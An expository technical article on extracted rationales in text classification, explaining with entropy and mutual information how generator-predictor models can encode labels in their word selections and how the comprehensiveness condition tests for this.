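# Comprehensiveness as a test of extracted rationales: using the unselected text to detect hidden label information

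## Extracted rationales and the measures of information they use

An extracted rationale is a set of words taken from a text to explain the label that a model gives the text. Beer reviews have been the standard test material. Drinkers on the website BeerAdvocate review a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste. One reviewer calls a beer "really cloudy, lots of sediment, washed out yellow color", compares it to swamp water, and ends with "no head, no lacing" (the head is the foam on top, and lacing is the foam that clings to the glass). The label for appearance is negative. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) prints this review with the rationale its model extracted: "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The word "lots" is a little odd without "of sediment", but a person who saw only these six words would still guess the label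 and accept most of them as reasons for it.

### The generator and the predictor

The usual design for extracting rationales comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). It uses two neural networks, a generator and a predictor (called the encoder in the paper). The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection, and the words to keep are then drawn at random using these probabilities. The predictor receives only the selected words and has to produce the label from them. Both networks learn from the labels alone, without marked rationales, and a selection counts as good when the predictor does well with it. This makes cheating possible, because the choice of words can itself signal the label.

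Each word is either selected or skipped, so the gradients normally used to train a network cannot pass directly through the selection. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections for each review, computed the loss for each, and adjusted the generator to make selections with lower loss more probable. The loss combined the squared error of the predicted rating, a penalty for each selected word, and a penalty for each switch between selecting and skipping, which favours phrases over scattered words.

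This design is still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) build it from BERT, a pretrained language model, and from BERT's counterparts for images. They replace the per-word penalty with a penalty for missing a target length. For most of their movie-review models, the target is 10% of the text. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a paper on classifying very long texts, lists such "selector-predictor" models among the broad approaches to explaining language models, alongside altering the input, analysing attention and analysing gradients.

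Some notation makes the design exact. Let X be the text, with words X_1 to X_L, and let Y be its label. The generator outputs a mask Z, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per word. The rationale R and its complement R^c are then, at each position i,

R_i = Z_i · X_i

R^c_i = (1 − Z_i) · X_i

A network stores each word as a list of numbers, so multiplying by one leaves the word unchanged and multiplying by zero blanks it. Applying the mask 0, 0, 1, 1 to the last four words of the beer review, "no head no lacing", gives the rationale (blank, blank, no, lacing). The complement is (no, head, blank, blank), so each of the four words appears in exactly one of the two.

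Because the blanks keep their places, the predictor receives the selected words, their positions and the size of every gap. The same is true of the variant in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which replaces each hidden word with a special token that never occurs in real input.

### Label information in bits

To say how much a rationale reveals about a label, one needs a unit. Suppose that half the reviews in a collection are negative and half are positive. Guessing a label before reading anything is then like calling a fair coin, and the uncertainty is one bit, the content of one yes-or-no answer. Entropy extends this to any distribution of labels:

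H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and p(y) is the share of texts that carry label y. The fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If nine reviews in ten were positive, the entropy would drop to about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "positive" would usually be right. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced the measure.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|R), is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. It is the average of the label's entropy given each possible rationale, weighted by how often that rationale occurs. For example, a generator might select one word from each review. In a quarter of the reviews it selects "gross", and those reviews are all negative. In another quarter it selects "gorgeous", and those are all positive. In the remaining half it selects "yellow", and those are split evenly between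 negative and positive. The first two words leave no uncertainty and "yellow" leaves one bit, so H(Y|R) is ¼·0 + ¼·0 + ½·1, or half a bit.

Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has fallen:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.5, again half a bit. The entropy of the label does not depend on the generator, so maximising mutual information also minimises H(Y|R). *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training objective for classification in these terms.

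None of this can be computed directly for real reviews, because there are far too many possible rationales and most occur only once. Instead, we can use a trained predictor and its loss, which for classification is usually cross-entropy. If the predictor gives probability q(y|r) to the correct label y after receiving rationale r, its loss is −log₂ q(y|r) bits. The loss is near zero when the predictor is confident in the right label and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

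The connection to conditional entropy takes one line of algebra. Write p(y|r) for the true share of label y among texts with rationale r. Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging over all texts gives

average loss = H(Y|R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The lowest loss any predictor can reach is therefore H(Y|R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known.

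The invented generator shows both terms at work. After "yellow", the best predictor gives each label probability 0.5 and pays one bit. A predictor that gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 pays 0.15 bits on the negative reviews and 3.32 bits on the positive ones, about 1.74 on average. Of that, one bit is real uncertainty and 0.74 is the predictor's own error. (Most software uses natural logarithms, in which one bit appears as 0.693.)

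A trained predictor's loss is therefore an estimate of H(Y|R) that errs on the high side, if one measures it on many texts that the predictor did not train on. A network that has memorised its training texts can have a loss below H(Y|R) on them. In a related setting, researchers train small models to find out what a larger network's internal representations contain. For this, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) recommends using the strongest model available, since researchers can mistake a weak model's failures for missing information. Yu and colleagues give the lowest loss as −H(Y|R), with a stray minus sign, but the sign is right in their later comparison of the two entropies.

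*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that the difference between two overestimates can be either too high or too low. The problem is mild for I(Y;R), because counting the labels gives H(Y) almost exactly. It is worse for comprehensiveness, which compares the uncertainty left by the complement with the uncertainty left by the rationale. Both values come from trained predictors, and one may be much further from its optimum than the other.

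The discussion above applies to classifiers. Lei and colleagues predicted ratings on a continuous scale and used squared error, whose lowest achievable value is the average variance of the rating given the rationale. This variance also reflects how much the rationale reveals about the rating, but it isn't measured in bits.

### Sufficiency and compactness

Yu and colleagues state formally what a good rationale should satisfy. Sufficiency requires that the label have the same probabilities given the rationale as given the whole text:

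p(Y|R) = p(Y|X)

In terms of entropy, sufficiency means that H(Y|R) = H(Y|X), so the rationale keeps all the information the text has about the label. H(Y|R) is never smaller than H(Y|X), because a generator that uses only the text can lose information about the label but cannot add any. If the full reviews in the invented collection determine every label, the one-word rationales lose half a bit of information about it.

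*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses "sufficiency" differently, to mean the change in a given model's confidence when its input is reduced to the rationale. The equation above does not involve any particular model.

Taken alone, sufficiency is too easy. Set every entry of the mask to one, and the rationale is the whole text. The two sides of the equation are then identical and the reader has learned nothing about which words mattered. Compactness rules this out with two limits:

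Σ Z_i ≤ s  and  Σ |Z_i − Z_{i−1}| ≤ c

The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts how often the mask switches on or off. In the beer review, the rationale has six of the twenty words, in four pieces. The mask switches on at the start of each piece and off after it, so the second sum is eight.

Researchers choose s and c by hand. In their experiments on reviews of appearance alone, Yu and colleagues held rationales to an average of eight words in four pieces, a length they set after having people look at a small set of the data. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is interpretable, then optimise sufficiency within a length limit. The assumption is reasonable, but a selection can be as short as a single comma without being a reason for anything.

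### Faithful or plausible, model or data

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists three purposes for rationales. A person may dispute a decision by pointing to words that the model wrongly left out. A developer may want to know whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from making the wrong prediction from the right ones. A user who does not know the answer may decide how far to trust the model by checking whether the words it selected look sensible.

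For all of these, it matters whether the rationale is faithful or merely plausible, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg draw in a companion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model works.

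They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model. They therefore argue that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

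The rule affects how to interpret the early results. Lei and colleagues report that about 96% of the words selected for appearance fell in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights. This is good evidence that the words were on topic, but it does not show how the predictor used them.

Supporters of the design argue that its construction makes the rationales faithful. The predictor never receives the unselected words, so they cannot influence what it does with the rationale. Dai and Goebel call the rationales faithful for this reason, and the claim is correct for the predictor. But the generator reads the whole text, and its choice of words is part of how the system reaches its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that being the predictor's only input is too weak a requirement, because the predictor may not use the words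 in the way a reader assumes.

A rationale may be meant to explain a particular model's prediction or the relation between texts and labels in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that these two aims can lead to different explanations even for a very simple model. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with two versions of Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. One version gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it, while the other gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

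Chen and colleagues hold that each answer is right for its own purpose. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one fitted model and wants every gene that carries information. People go wrong when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this mistake in business research, where researchers turn statements about predicted outcomes into statements about the outcomes themselves. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) attribute the error to the fact that the model represents the world while the explanation represents the model, which puts the explanation one step further from the world.

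Rationale extraction does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Liu and colleagues classify it as "data-centric", because the generator learns to find words that account for the true label, and they ask whether a rationale that is faithful to the predictor is also faithful to the dataset. The entropies make that question precise. H(Y|R) concerns the true label Y. If Y is replaced with the predictor's own output Ŷ, the entropy H(Ŷ|R) is always zero, whether R is "pretty gross" or a comma, because the predictor computes Ŷ from R alone.

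## How a rationale can reveal the label without containing evidence

A comma can be sufficient to predict the true label if the generator selects it only in texts of one class. Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this kind of failure degeneration. The generator and predictor use uninformative words or positions as a code for the label, so the rationale predicts the label well but contains no evidence for it.

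### The first word or the last

Their toy case has two labels, 0 and 1, and the text always determines the label. The generator selects the first word when Y = 0 and the last word when Y = 1. Two beer reviews from the paper can illustrate this if we ignore punctuation. The negative review (Y = 0) opens with "really cloudy" and closes with "no lacing", so its rationale is "really". The positive review (Y = 1) praises a "huge tan head" that leaves "thick lacing", so its rationale is "lacing". The negative review also ends in "lacing", but the generator doesn't select the word there.

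The generator isn't given the label, but a capable generator can infer it from the text. It can then signal the label by selecting only the first word for label 0 and only a later word for label 1. The predictor receives that word with blanks in place of the rest of the text, and can predict the label without error from the word's position.

The rationale therefore passes both of the tests introduced so far. It is exactly sufficient, because the position of the word determines the label, and it is compact, because it is a single word. The six-word rationale "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross", "no lacing" could not predict the label any better and would incur a larger length penalty, so a training objective that rewards only prediction and brevity ranks the code above the evidence.

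Yet the rationale doesn't explain the label. The generator has already classified the review and the predictor only decodes the result, so the output would stay the same if "quite" or "the" replaced "really". Every negative review gets its first word as a rationale, whatever the drinker complained about, and someone who wants to dispute the label finds nothing in "really" to argue with. The mentions of sediment and swamp water are all in the complement, which is why Yu and colleagues proposed to look there.

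Giving the predictor the selected words without their positions would defeat the toy code, but a code can also depend on which words are selected. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a generator that selects one comma when Y = 0 and one full stop when Y = 1. Most reviews contain both marks, so the generator can usually pick either.

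### How much information a mask can carry

The toy code needs only two masks, and a generator has far more than that to choose from. If it selects k words from a text of L words, there are C(L, k) possible masks, the number of ways to pick k things out of L. The mask alone can then carry up to

log₂ C(L, k) bits

The choice of one word out of 100 can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a binary label needs only one. Two words out of 100 allow 4,950 masks, or 12.3 bits, and ten words allow about 44 bits. Requiring the ten words to be consecutive still leaves 6.5 bits, because the passage can start at any of 91 places. No limit on length or continuity can remove the problem altogether while the generator still has a choice, because the capacity drops below one bit only when a single mask remains.

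Jethani and colleagues used this kind of counting to show what joint training rewards. Suppose the label is a function of the input, and there are K classes and D features (words or pixels), with K ≤ D. Suppose the generator and predictor train together on an objective that rewards accurate prediction and penalizes each additional selected feature. Their Lemma 1 states that the best possible solution selects at most one feature from each input.

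The proof constructs a code in which the position of the selected feature identifies the class. The predictor needs log₂ K bits to name the right class. There are D + 1 masks with at most one selected feature: the empty mask, and one for each feature. That is enough to give every class its own position. The generator works out the class and selects the feature at that position, and the predictor looks up the corresponding class. Because the prediction is already perfect, selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

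Under the lemma, a single selected feature can be evidence rather than a code. If every text contained one word that determined its label, selecting that word would also be perfectly accurate. But most texts have no such word, and for them the one-feature optimum has to encode the label in the mask. With two classes, the code can use even fewer words, since the generator can select one word for one class and nothing for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the ways to hide a label and call it the default class.

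Real labels are often uncertain even given the full text, and Jethani and colleagues extend the result to cover this case. Each mask can stand for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. A text of 100 words has 101 masks with at most one selected word, one for each whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 that the probability of "positive" could take. Allowing up to two selected words increases the number of masks to 5,051.

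Both results describe the best solution, which training may never reach. INVASE, one of the jointly trained methods that Jethani and colleagues tested on images, seemed to optimise poorly and selected roughly the same pixels for every image.

### Codes in trained models

The clearest case comes from the same experiments. L2X, a method from 2018, also trains its selector and predictor together. Jethani and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and allowed it one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of 10,000 held-out images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received whole images. The brightness of one pixel gives very little information about which digit an image shows, but its position among 784 pixels can carry 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits. A separate predictor, trained on randomly masked images, was only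 11.4% accurate when given the same pixels, which is roughly the rate expected from guessing. A second jointly trained model, which they built as a baseline, marked the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

Examples from text are less clear. Yu and colleagues trained the model of Lei and colleagues on beer reviews of appearance alone, penalising rationales with more than three pieces or more than a fifth of the words. The model tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the generator had learned to use some colours for positive labels and others for negative ones. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, which they take as a sign that this use of colours did not generalise.

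That reading is plausible but far from certain. A review usually names only a colour or two, so the generator has little freedom to pick one that suits the label. Colour may also be real evidence, since the drinker who wrote "washed out yellow" probably meant it as a complaint. A generator that had inferred the label and encoded it well would lose hardly any accuracy, so the drop fits just as well with colours being real but weak evidence. Yu and colleagues call the colours only a clue.

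Punctuation is harder to defend as evidence. Liu and colleagues (2025) print a positive review of a beer's appearance ("murky, semi-opaque honey") for which the whole rationale is a single full stop. They label the example cherry-picked. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, shows a negative review of a beer's aroma that complains of "stale cereal grains", and the rationale is one dash. Both reviews use dashes to set off headings ("a -" for appearance, "s -" for smell). A dash can hardly be a reason for a bad score, so the useful information must come from the fact that the generator selected it.

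To look for signs of this across whole datasets, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right on 69% of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and on 41% of news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25%. On a dataset with three classes, it did no better than guessing. For FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor one after the other, the classifier still did better than guessing on the film reviews (54%) and the news (35%), but by a smaller margin, so joint training may not be the only source of the signal.

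Jacovi and Goldberg add that none of this proves that the predictor uses the mask. A mask that selects real evidence can also correlate with the label. For example, if disappointed viewers tended to put their verdict in the last line, masks that selected verdicts would differ between good and bad reviews. In a second, slightly more telling test, the classifier received only counts of commas, full stops, dashes and similar marks, the number of capital letters, and the length of the text. Counts from whole film reviews predicted the model's decision 51% of the time, and counts from the rationales 58%, so selection had made punctuation and length more informative than they were in the original reviews.

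Liu and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a generator to encode the label in its selection. Using beer reviews of palate, the feel of a beer in the mouth, they trained it to select the first word for one label and skip it for the other. They stopped once this choice matched the label about 75% of the time, then trained the generator and predictor together as usual. The finished system reached 87.6% accuracy on test reviews. Its F1 against human-marked rationales (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) was 8.8. Without the initial training step, the same design reached 90.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.5.

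So accuracy hardly registered a change that ruined the rationales. I would put less weight on the exact figure of 87.6%, though.

The 2025 paper counts 785 positive and 20 negative palate reviews with human annotations. If these were the test reviews, the accuracy measures performance almost entirely on positive reviews. The digits are better evidence that a code can carry over to new data.

### How a code can begin

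Apart from the planted one, these codes arise during training, and Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022. Early on, the generator selects text more or less at random, and the predictor learns whatever happens to distinguish the selections for one label from those for the other. The generator then moves towards selections that this predictor classifies correctly, even if they are meaningless. Liu and colleagues also found that the predictor learns faster than the generator, and that rationales agreed best with human ones when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's.

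In 2025 Liu and colleagues isolated the first step of this process. They removed prediction from the generator's objective and left only the constraints on length and continuity, so it selected a random 10% of each aroma review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

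The 58% figure probably understates the evidence in the fragments. The full-text predictor had not been trained on reviews that were nine-tenths blank, and a network can do badly on unfamiliar input even when the evidence is there. Random fragments evidently do contain some sentiment. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on random selections from reviews, and on the appearance label it reached 65.7% with a tenth of the words and 72.3% with a fifth.

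Memorisation seems to explain most of the remaining gap to 95%. The training set has about 30,000 aroma reviews averaging 144 words, so a random tenth of a review is about fourteen words that will rarely occur together again. A large enough network can learn the label of each such fragment separately. The predictor did poorly on validation data, as expected if it had memorised fragments. A code would also work on validation data, because the generator would apply the same rule to new reviews and the predictor could still decode the masks. This generator also had no feedback about labels that it could use to build a code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a predictor will fit meaningless fragments, but weak evidence that two networks will settle on a code.

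Liu and colleagues' explanation also covers the second step. A predictor trains on pairs of a rationale R (Z in the paper) and a label Y. These pairs come from P(Y, R | g), because a particular generator g selected every rationale. Earlier work treated them as samples from P(Y, R), as if they reflected how words and labels go together in the data. But a pattern that is independent of the label in the texts may depend on it among the rationales that g selects.

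Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each contains both a comma and a full stop. The presence of a full stop then reveals nothing about the label. An untrained generator selects one of the two marks from each review. By chance, because of its starting weights, it selects the full stop in 300 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones. Now 60% of the full-stop rationales come from positive reviews, and 60% of the comma rationales come from negative ones.

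A predictor that fits these pairs will give "positive" a probability of 0.6 when it receives a full stop and 0.4 when it receives a comma. For a positive review, the loss is therefore 0.74 bits if the generator selects the full stop and 1.32 bits if it selects the comma. The next update moves the generator towards full stops in positive reviews and, by the same arithmetic, towards commas in negative ones. Once the generator selects the full stop in 450 positive reviews and only 50 negative ones, and the predictor has been fitted to the new pairs, the two losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, so a small imbalance that arose by accident has become a strong incentive.

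In this example, the model creates the correlation, which was absent from the data, so cleaning the dataset will not remove it. A spurious cue, by contrast, correlates with the label in the texts themselves.

Yu and colleagues think such codes are less likely to arise when the labels are ratings on a scale, because a graded error gives the generator more to learn from. When they trained the model of Lei and colleagues on ratings, 90.1% of the selected words agreed with human annotations, compared with 86.1% for binary labels. This may partly explain why the original results looked so good. Ratings can only discourage these codes by changing how training goes, though, because a mask has ample capacity to encode graded predictions.

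### Generators that predict the label first

The feedback described above works only if the generator can tell positive reviews from negative ones, because otherwise it can't put the full stops in the right places. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, credit Jacovi and Goldberg with the general point that any generator able to form a good internal representation of the label can cause degeneration. They add that maximising mutual information does not prevent this if the two networks are powerful enough to develop a common code or already share biases from pretraining. A better generator therefore carries a greater risk of degeneration.

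Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with their "introspective" generator. They worried that a generator without direct access to the label it was meant to justify might miss the relevant clues. In their design, an ordinary classifier first reads the full text and predicts a label, and the generator then chooses the mask using both the text and this predicted label. The hard part of any code is working out the label, and the classifier has already done that. The generator only has to encode one bit in its choice of words, and the predictor can then be as accurate as the classifier, whether or not those words are evidence for the label.

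The results fit this closely. With 10% of the words selected, the introspective generator raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier given the full texts, but the share of selected words that agreed with human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. With 20% selected, the share of the annotated words that it found fell from 80.0% to 59.6%. For the swamp-water review, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no". Still, random selection agrees with the annotations only about 18% of the time, so most of the introspective generator's selections were on topic, and it seems to have mixed evidence with words that only encode the label.

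A code can also look like an ordinary rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". In their imaginary dataset, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". The generator has learned from human rationales, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore predicts a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Because it selects "disappointed" only after predicting the label, the word becomes as reliable a signal as "Iran". A reader would see a sensible rationale and an understandable mistake. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, even though neither word would appear in the rationale.

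## The comprehensiveness condition and its conditional entropies

A generator that relies on a code has no need to select the evidence, so the evidence usually remains among the words it left out. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues turn this observation into a requirement, the comprehensiveness condition:

H(Y|R^c) ≥ H(Y|R) + h

Someone who has only the complement must be, on average, at least h bits more uncertain about the label than someone who has only the rationale. The designer chooses the margin h, which must be positive because with h = 0 a rationale would pass even if the complement were equally informative.

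According to Yu and colleagues, the condition makes the generator collect all the relevant words, which explains the name "comprehensiveness". They consider it more important that the condition also rules out degeneration, which sufficiency and compactness alone allow.

### The margin in bits

Both entropies measure what remains of the same initial uncertainty, H(Y). Subtracting each of them from H(Y) turns the condition into a comparison of information:

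I(Y;R) − I(Y;R^c) ≥ h

This form shows how large h can be. The rationale's information, I(Y;R), cannot exceed I(X;Y), the information in the whole text. The complement's information, I(Y;R^c), cannot fall below zero. Therefore

h ≤ I(X;Y)

A generator reaches this limit only if its rationale is sufficient and the complement contains no information about the label. With two equally common labels, the limit is at most one bit, and it is lower if the text does not always determine the label. If nine reviews in ten are positive, the limit is at most 0.47 bits, so no generator could satisfy a margin of 0.5.

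The condition also requires the rationale to carry at least h bits of information about the label, because I(Y;R^c) is never negative. An empty rationale therefore always fails. At the largest feasible margin, comprehensiveness implies sufficiency. Smaller margins can leave much of the label information in the complement. Suppose the label has one bit of entropy, the rationale carries all of it, and h is 0.3. The complement can then keep 0.7 bits, enough for the best predictor to get at least 85% of the labels right.

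For the toy case, assume that the two labels are equally common. The text determines the label, so H(Y) and I(X;Y) are both one bit. The degenerate rationale is the first word for label 0 and the last word for label 1, so H(Y|R) = 0. The complement is the rest of the text. Removing "really" from the swamp-water review leaves every complaint in place, and even if it didn't, the position of the blank would reveal the label. So H(Y|R^c) is also 0, and the condition requires 0 ≥ 0 + h, which is false for every positive h. A generator that selects all the evidence, and whose blanks don't reveal the label, has H(Y|R) = 0 and H(Y|R^c) = 1, so it satisfies the condition for any h up to one bit.

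Few real rationales are that thorough. The six-word rationale that Yu and colleagues print for the same review leaves "swamp water" and "no head" in the complement, from which anyone would guess the label. This doesn't violate the condition, because both entropies are averages over all texts. But a generator could also take all the evidence in half of the reviews and use a code in the other half. H(Y|R) would be 0 and H(Y|R^c) would be 0.5, so the generator would pass at h = 0.5 although half of its rationales explained nothing. Passing on a collection of texts therefore doesn't show that any one rationale explains its label.

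### What the complement adds and what it says alone

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both concern label information in the complement, but they restrict different quantities. The first is the information that the complement adds for someone who already has the rationale:

I(Y;R^c|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,R^c)

The rationale R and its complement R^c together make up the whole text X, so H(Y|R,R^c) = H(Y|X). Sufficiency means that H(Y|R) = H(Y|X), or equivalently that I(Y;R^c|R) = 0. Comprehensiveness instead limits I(Y;R^c), the information that the complement gives about Y on its own.

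Either of I(Y;R^c) and I(Y;R^c|R) can be zero while the other is one bit. For example, suppose that every positive review says "good" or "not bad", every negative one says "bad" or "not good", and all four are equally common. A generator selects the adjective and leaves "not" in the complement. The presence of "not" is uninformative about the label by itself, since it occurs in half of the reviews of each kind, but together with the adjective it determines the label. Here I(Y;R^c) is 0 bits and I(Y;R^c|R) is 1 bit.

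The example also shows why the condition compares two entropies. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) paraphrases comprehensiveness as requiring that no one can infer the correct label from the unselected words alone. The adjectives would pass that version as a rationale, even though they don't predict the label either. They fail the original inequality because both entropies are one bit, so the difference is zero.

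*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the opposite case with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the rationale is "great", the second sentence still reveals the sentiment, so the complement is enough to determine the sentiment on its own but adds no information once the rationale is known.

The chain rule for mutual information connects the two quantities. One can add up the information in the whole text by starting from the rationale or by starting from the complement, and the totals must agree:

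I(Y;R) + I(Y;R^c|R) = I(Y;R^c) + I(Y;R|R^c)

If the rationale is sufficient, the second term on the left is zero, and rearranging gives

I(Y;R^c) = I(Y;R) − I(Y;R|R^c)

The last term is the label information that the rationale adds to what the complement already provides. Subtracting it from the rationale's total label information leaves the part that the complement also contains. Under sufficiency, then, all label information in the complement is also in the rationale, and the comprehensiveness condition reduces to I(Y;R|R^c) ≥ h.

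"Duplicates" has an exact sense here, taken from *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), which splits the information that several sources give about a variable into nonnegative parts. With two sources, some information is common to both, some is unique to each, and some appears only when they are combined, as with the meaning of "not" and "good". I(Y;R^c|R) is the sum of the complement's unique part and the combined part. Because neither part can be negative, both are zero when the sum is zero, and the only information the complement then has about Y is what it shares with R.

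The table gives the values for the four cases, in bits. The second row assumes that the blanks themselves give nothing away.

| Rationale | H(Y\|R) | H(Y\|R^c) | Largest h it satisfies | I(Y;R^c\|R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or last word, as a code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of two equally good pieces of evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The adjective without "not" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

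These entropies are all the same whether the generator uses a code or selects one of two equally good pieces of evidence, so no formula built from them can distinguish the two cases. A low H(Y|R^c) may mean that the generator used a code and left the evidence in the unselected text, or that the writer made the same point twice. To find out which, one has to examine what the selected words mean.

Text can also duplicate information about the label without restating the reason for it. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models beer reviews in which a hidden factor, such as a reputable brand, affects both smell and taste. Only the comments on smell cause the smell label. Each link in the model holds with probability 0.9, so the comments on taste match the smell label 75.6% of the time. The comments on smell provide 0.53 bits of information about the label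 and those on taste provide 0.20, but the comments on taste add nothing once the comments on smell are known. An ideal rationale, consisting of all the comments on smell, would therefore have a margin of 0.33 bits, below the feasible maximum of 0.53.

Liu and colleagues use the conditional quantity as their training criterion. They penalise any dependence between the label and the unselected words given the rationale, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They report F1 scores against human rationales up to 13.7% higher than those of earlier methods. They also prove that a rationale contains every direct cause of the label if it blocks all paths in the causal graph between the label and the remaining words. They present the criterion as a remedy for both degeneration and spurious cues.

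The argument is weaker when applied to degeneration. The proof treats the rationale as a fixed set of features, but a generator picks different words in each text, and R shows which ones it picked. In the toy case, the code makes I(Y;R^c|R) exactly zero without selecting any cause of the label. Since the code satisfies the criterion, if the method does discourage codes, the reason must be how the networks train.

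### The shape of the mask

The complement keeps a blank wherever the generator selected a word, so it displays the mask Z as clearly as the rationale does. This makes it possible to separate the information in the mask from the information in the words:

I(Y;R) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;R|Z)

I(Y;R^c) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;R^c|Z)

The first term is the same in both lines and drops out of the difference:

I(Y;R) − I(Y;R^c) = I(Y;R|Z) − I(Y;R^c|Z)

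A code that lies purely in the mask therefore contributes nothing to the margin. The first-word code would fail the condition even if every unselected word were replaced with gibberish, since a complement predictor could still get the label from the position of the blank. Codes that depend on which word the generator selects, such as a comma for one label and a full stop for the other, don't cancel in this way. The condition can detect those only through the evidence left in the complement.

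The cancellation may explain an odd result. Yu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the complements of their introspective generator, which predicts the label before it chooses the words. On reviews of appearance alone, this predictor was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the generator had selected words at random, although the rationales were of similar length. The introspective generator may have picked words with less evidence in them than random ones, or the complement predictor may have learned to infer the label from the pattern of blanks. Either would count against the rationales, and the accuracies don't show which happened.

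The same visibility can make a good rationale fail the test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the label says whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable explanation selects the object, but blanking it out leaves a hole whose position reveals the label. The reviews would have the same problem if unhappy drinkers put their verdict in the first line and happy ones in the last. In both cases I(Y;Z) is the entire bit, so the selected content has nothing left to add and even a good rationale has a margin of zero.

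Rong and colleagues found that such links can be very strong. They used standard attribution methods to mark the pixels most important to an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a new network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one of the methods, the network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that received the full images. Nobody had trained these masks to pass information to a predictor, so the class information probably came from the outlines of the objects.

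The effect appears to be much smaller in text, where words have no outline. In Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only test on the Elec dataset, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the classifier was right 60.8% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 58.4% for FRESH, which has no joint training. Because the two results are so close, a good part of the signal may be the harmless kind.

Making the mask independent of the label would remove the leak. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this in a test for image explanations, which makes I(Y;Z) exactly zero. A rationale generator can't easily do the same, because it has to put the mask where the evidence is.

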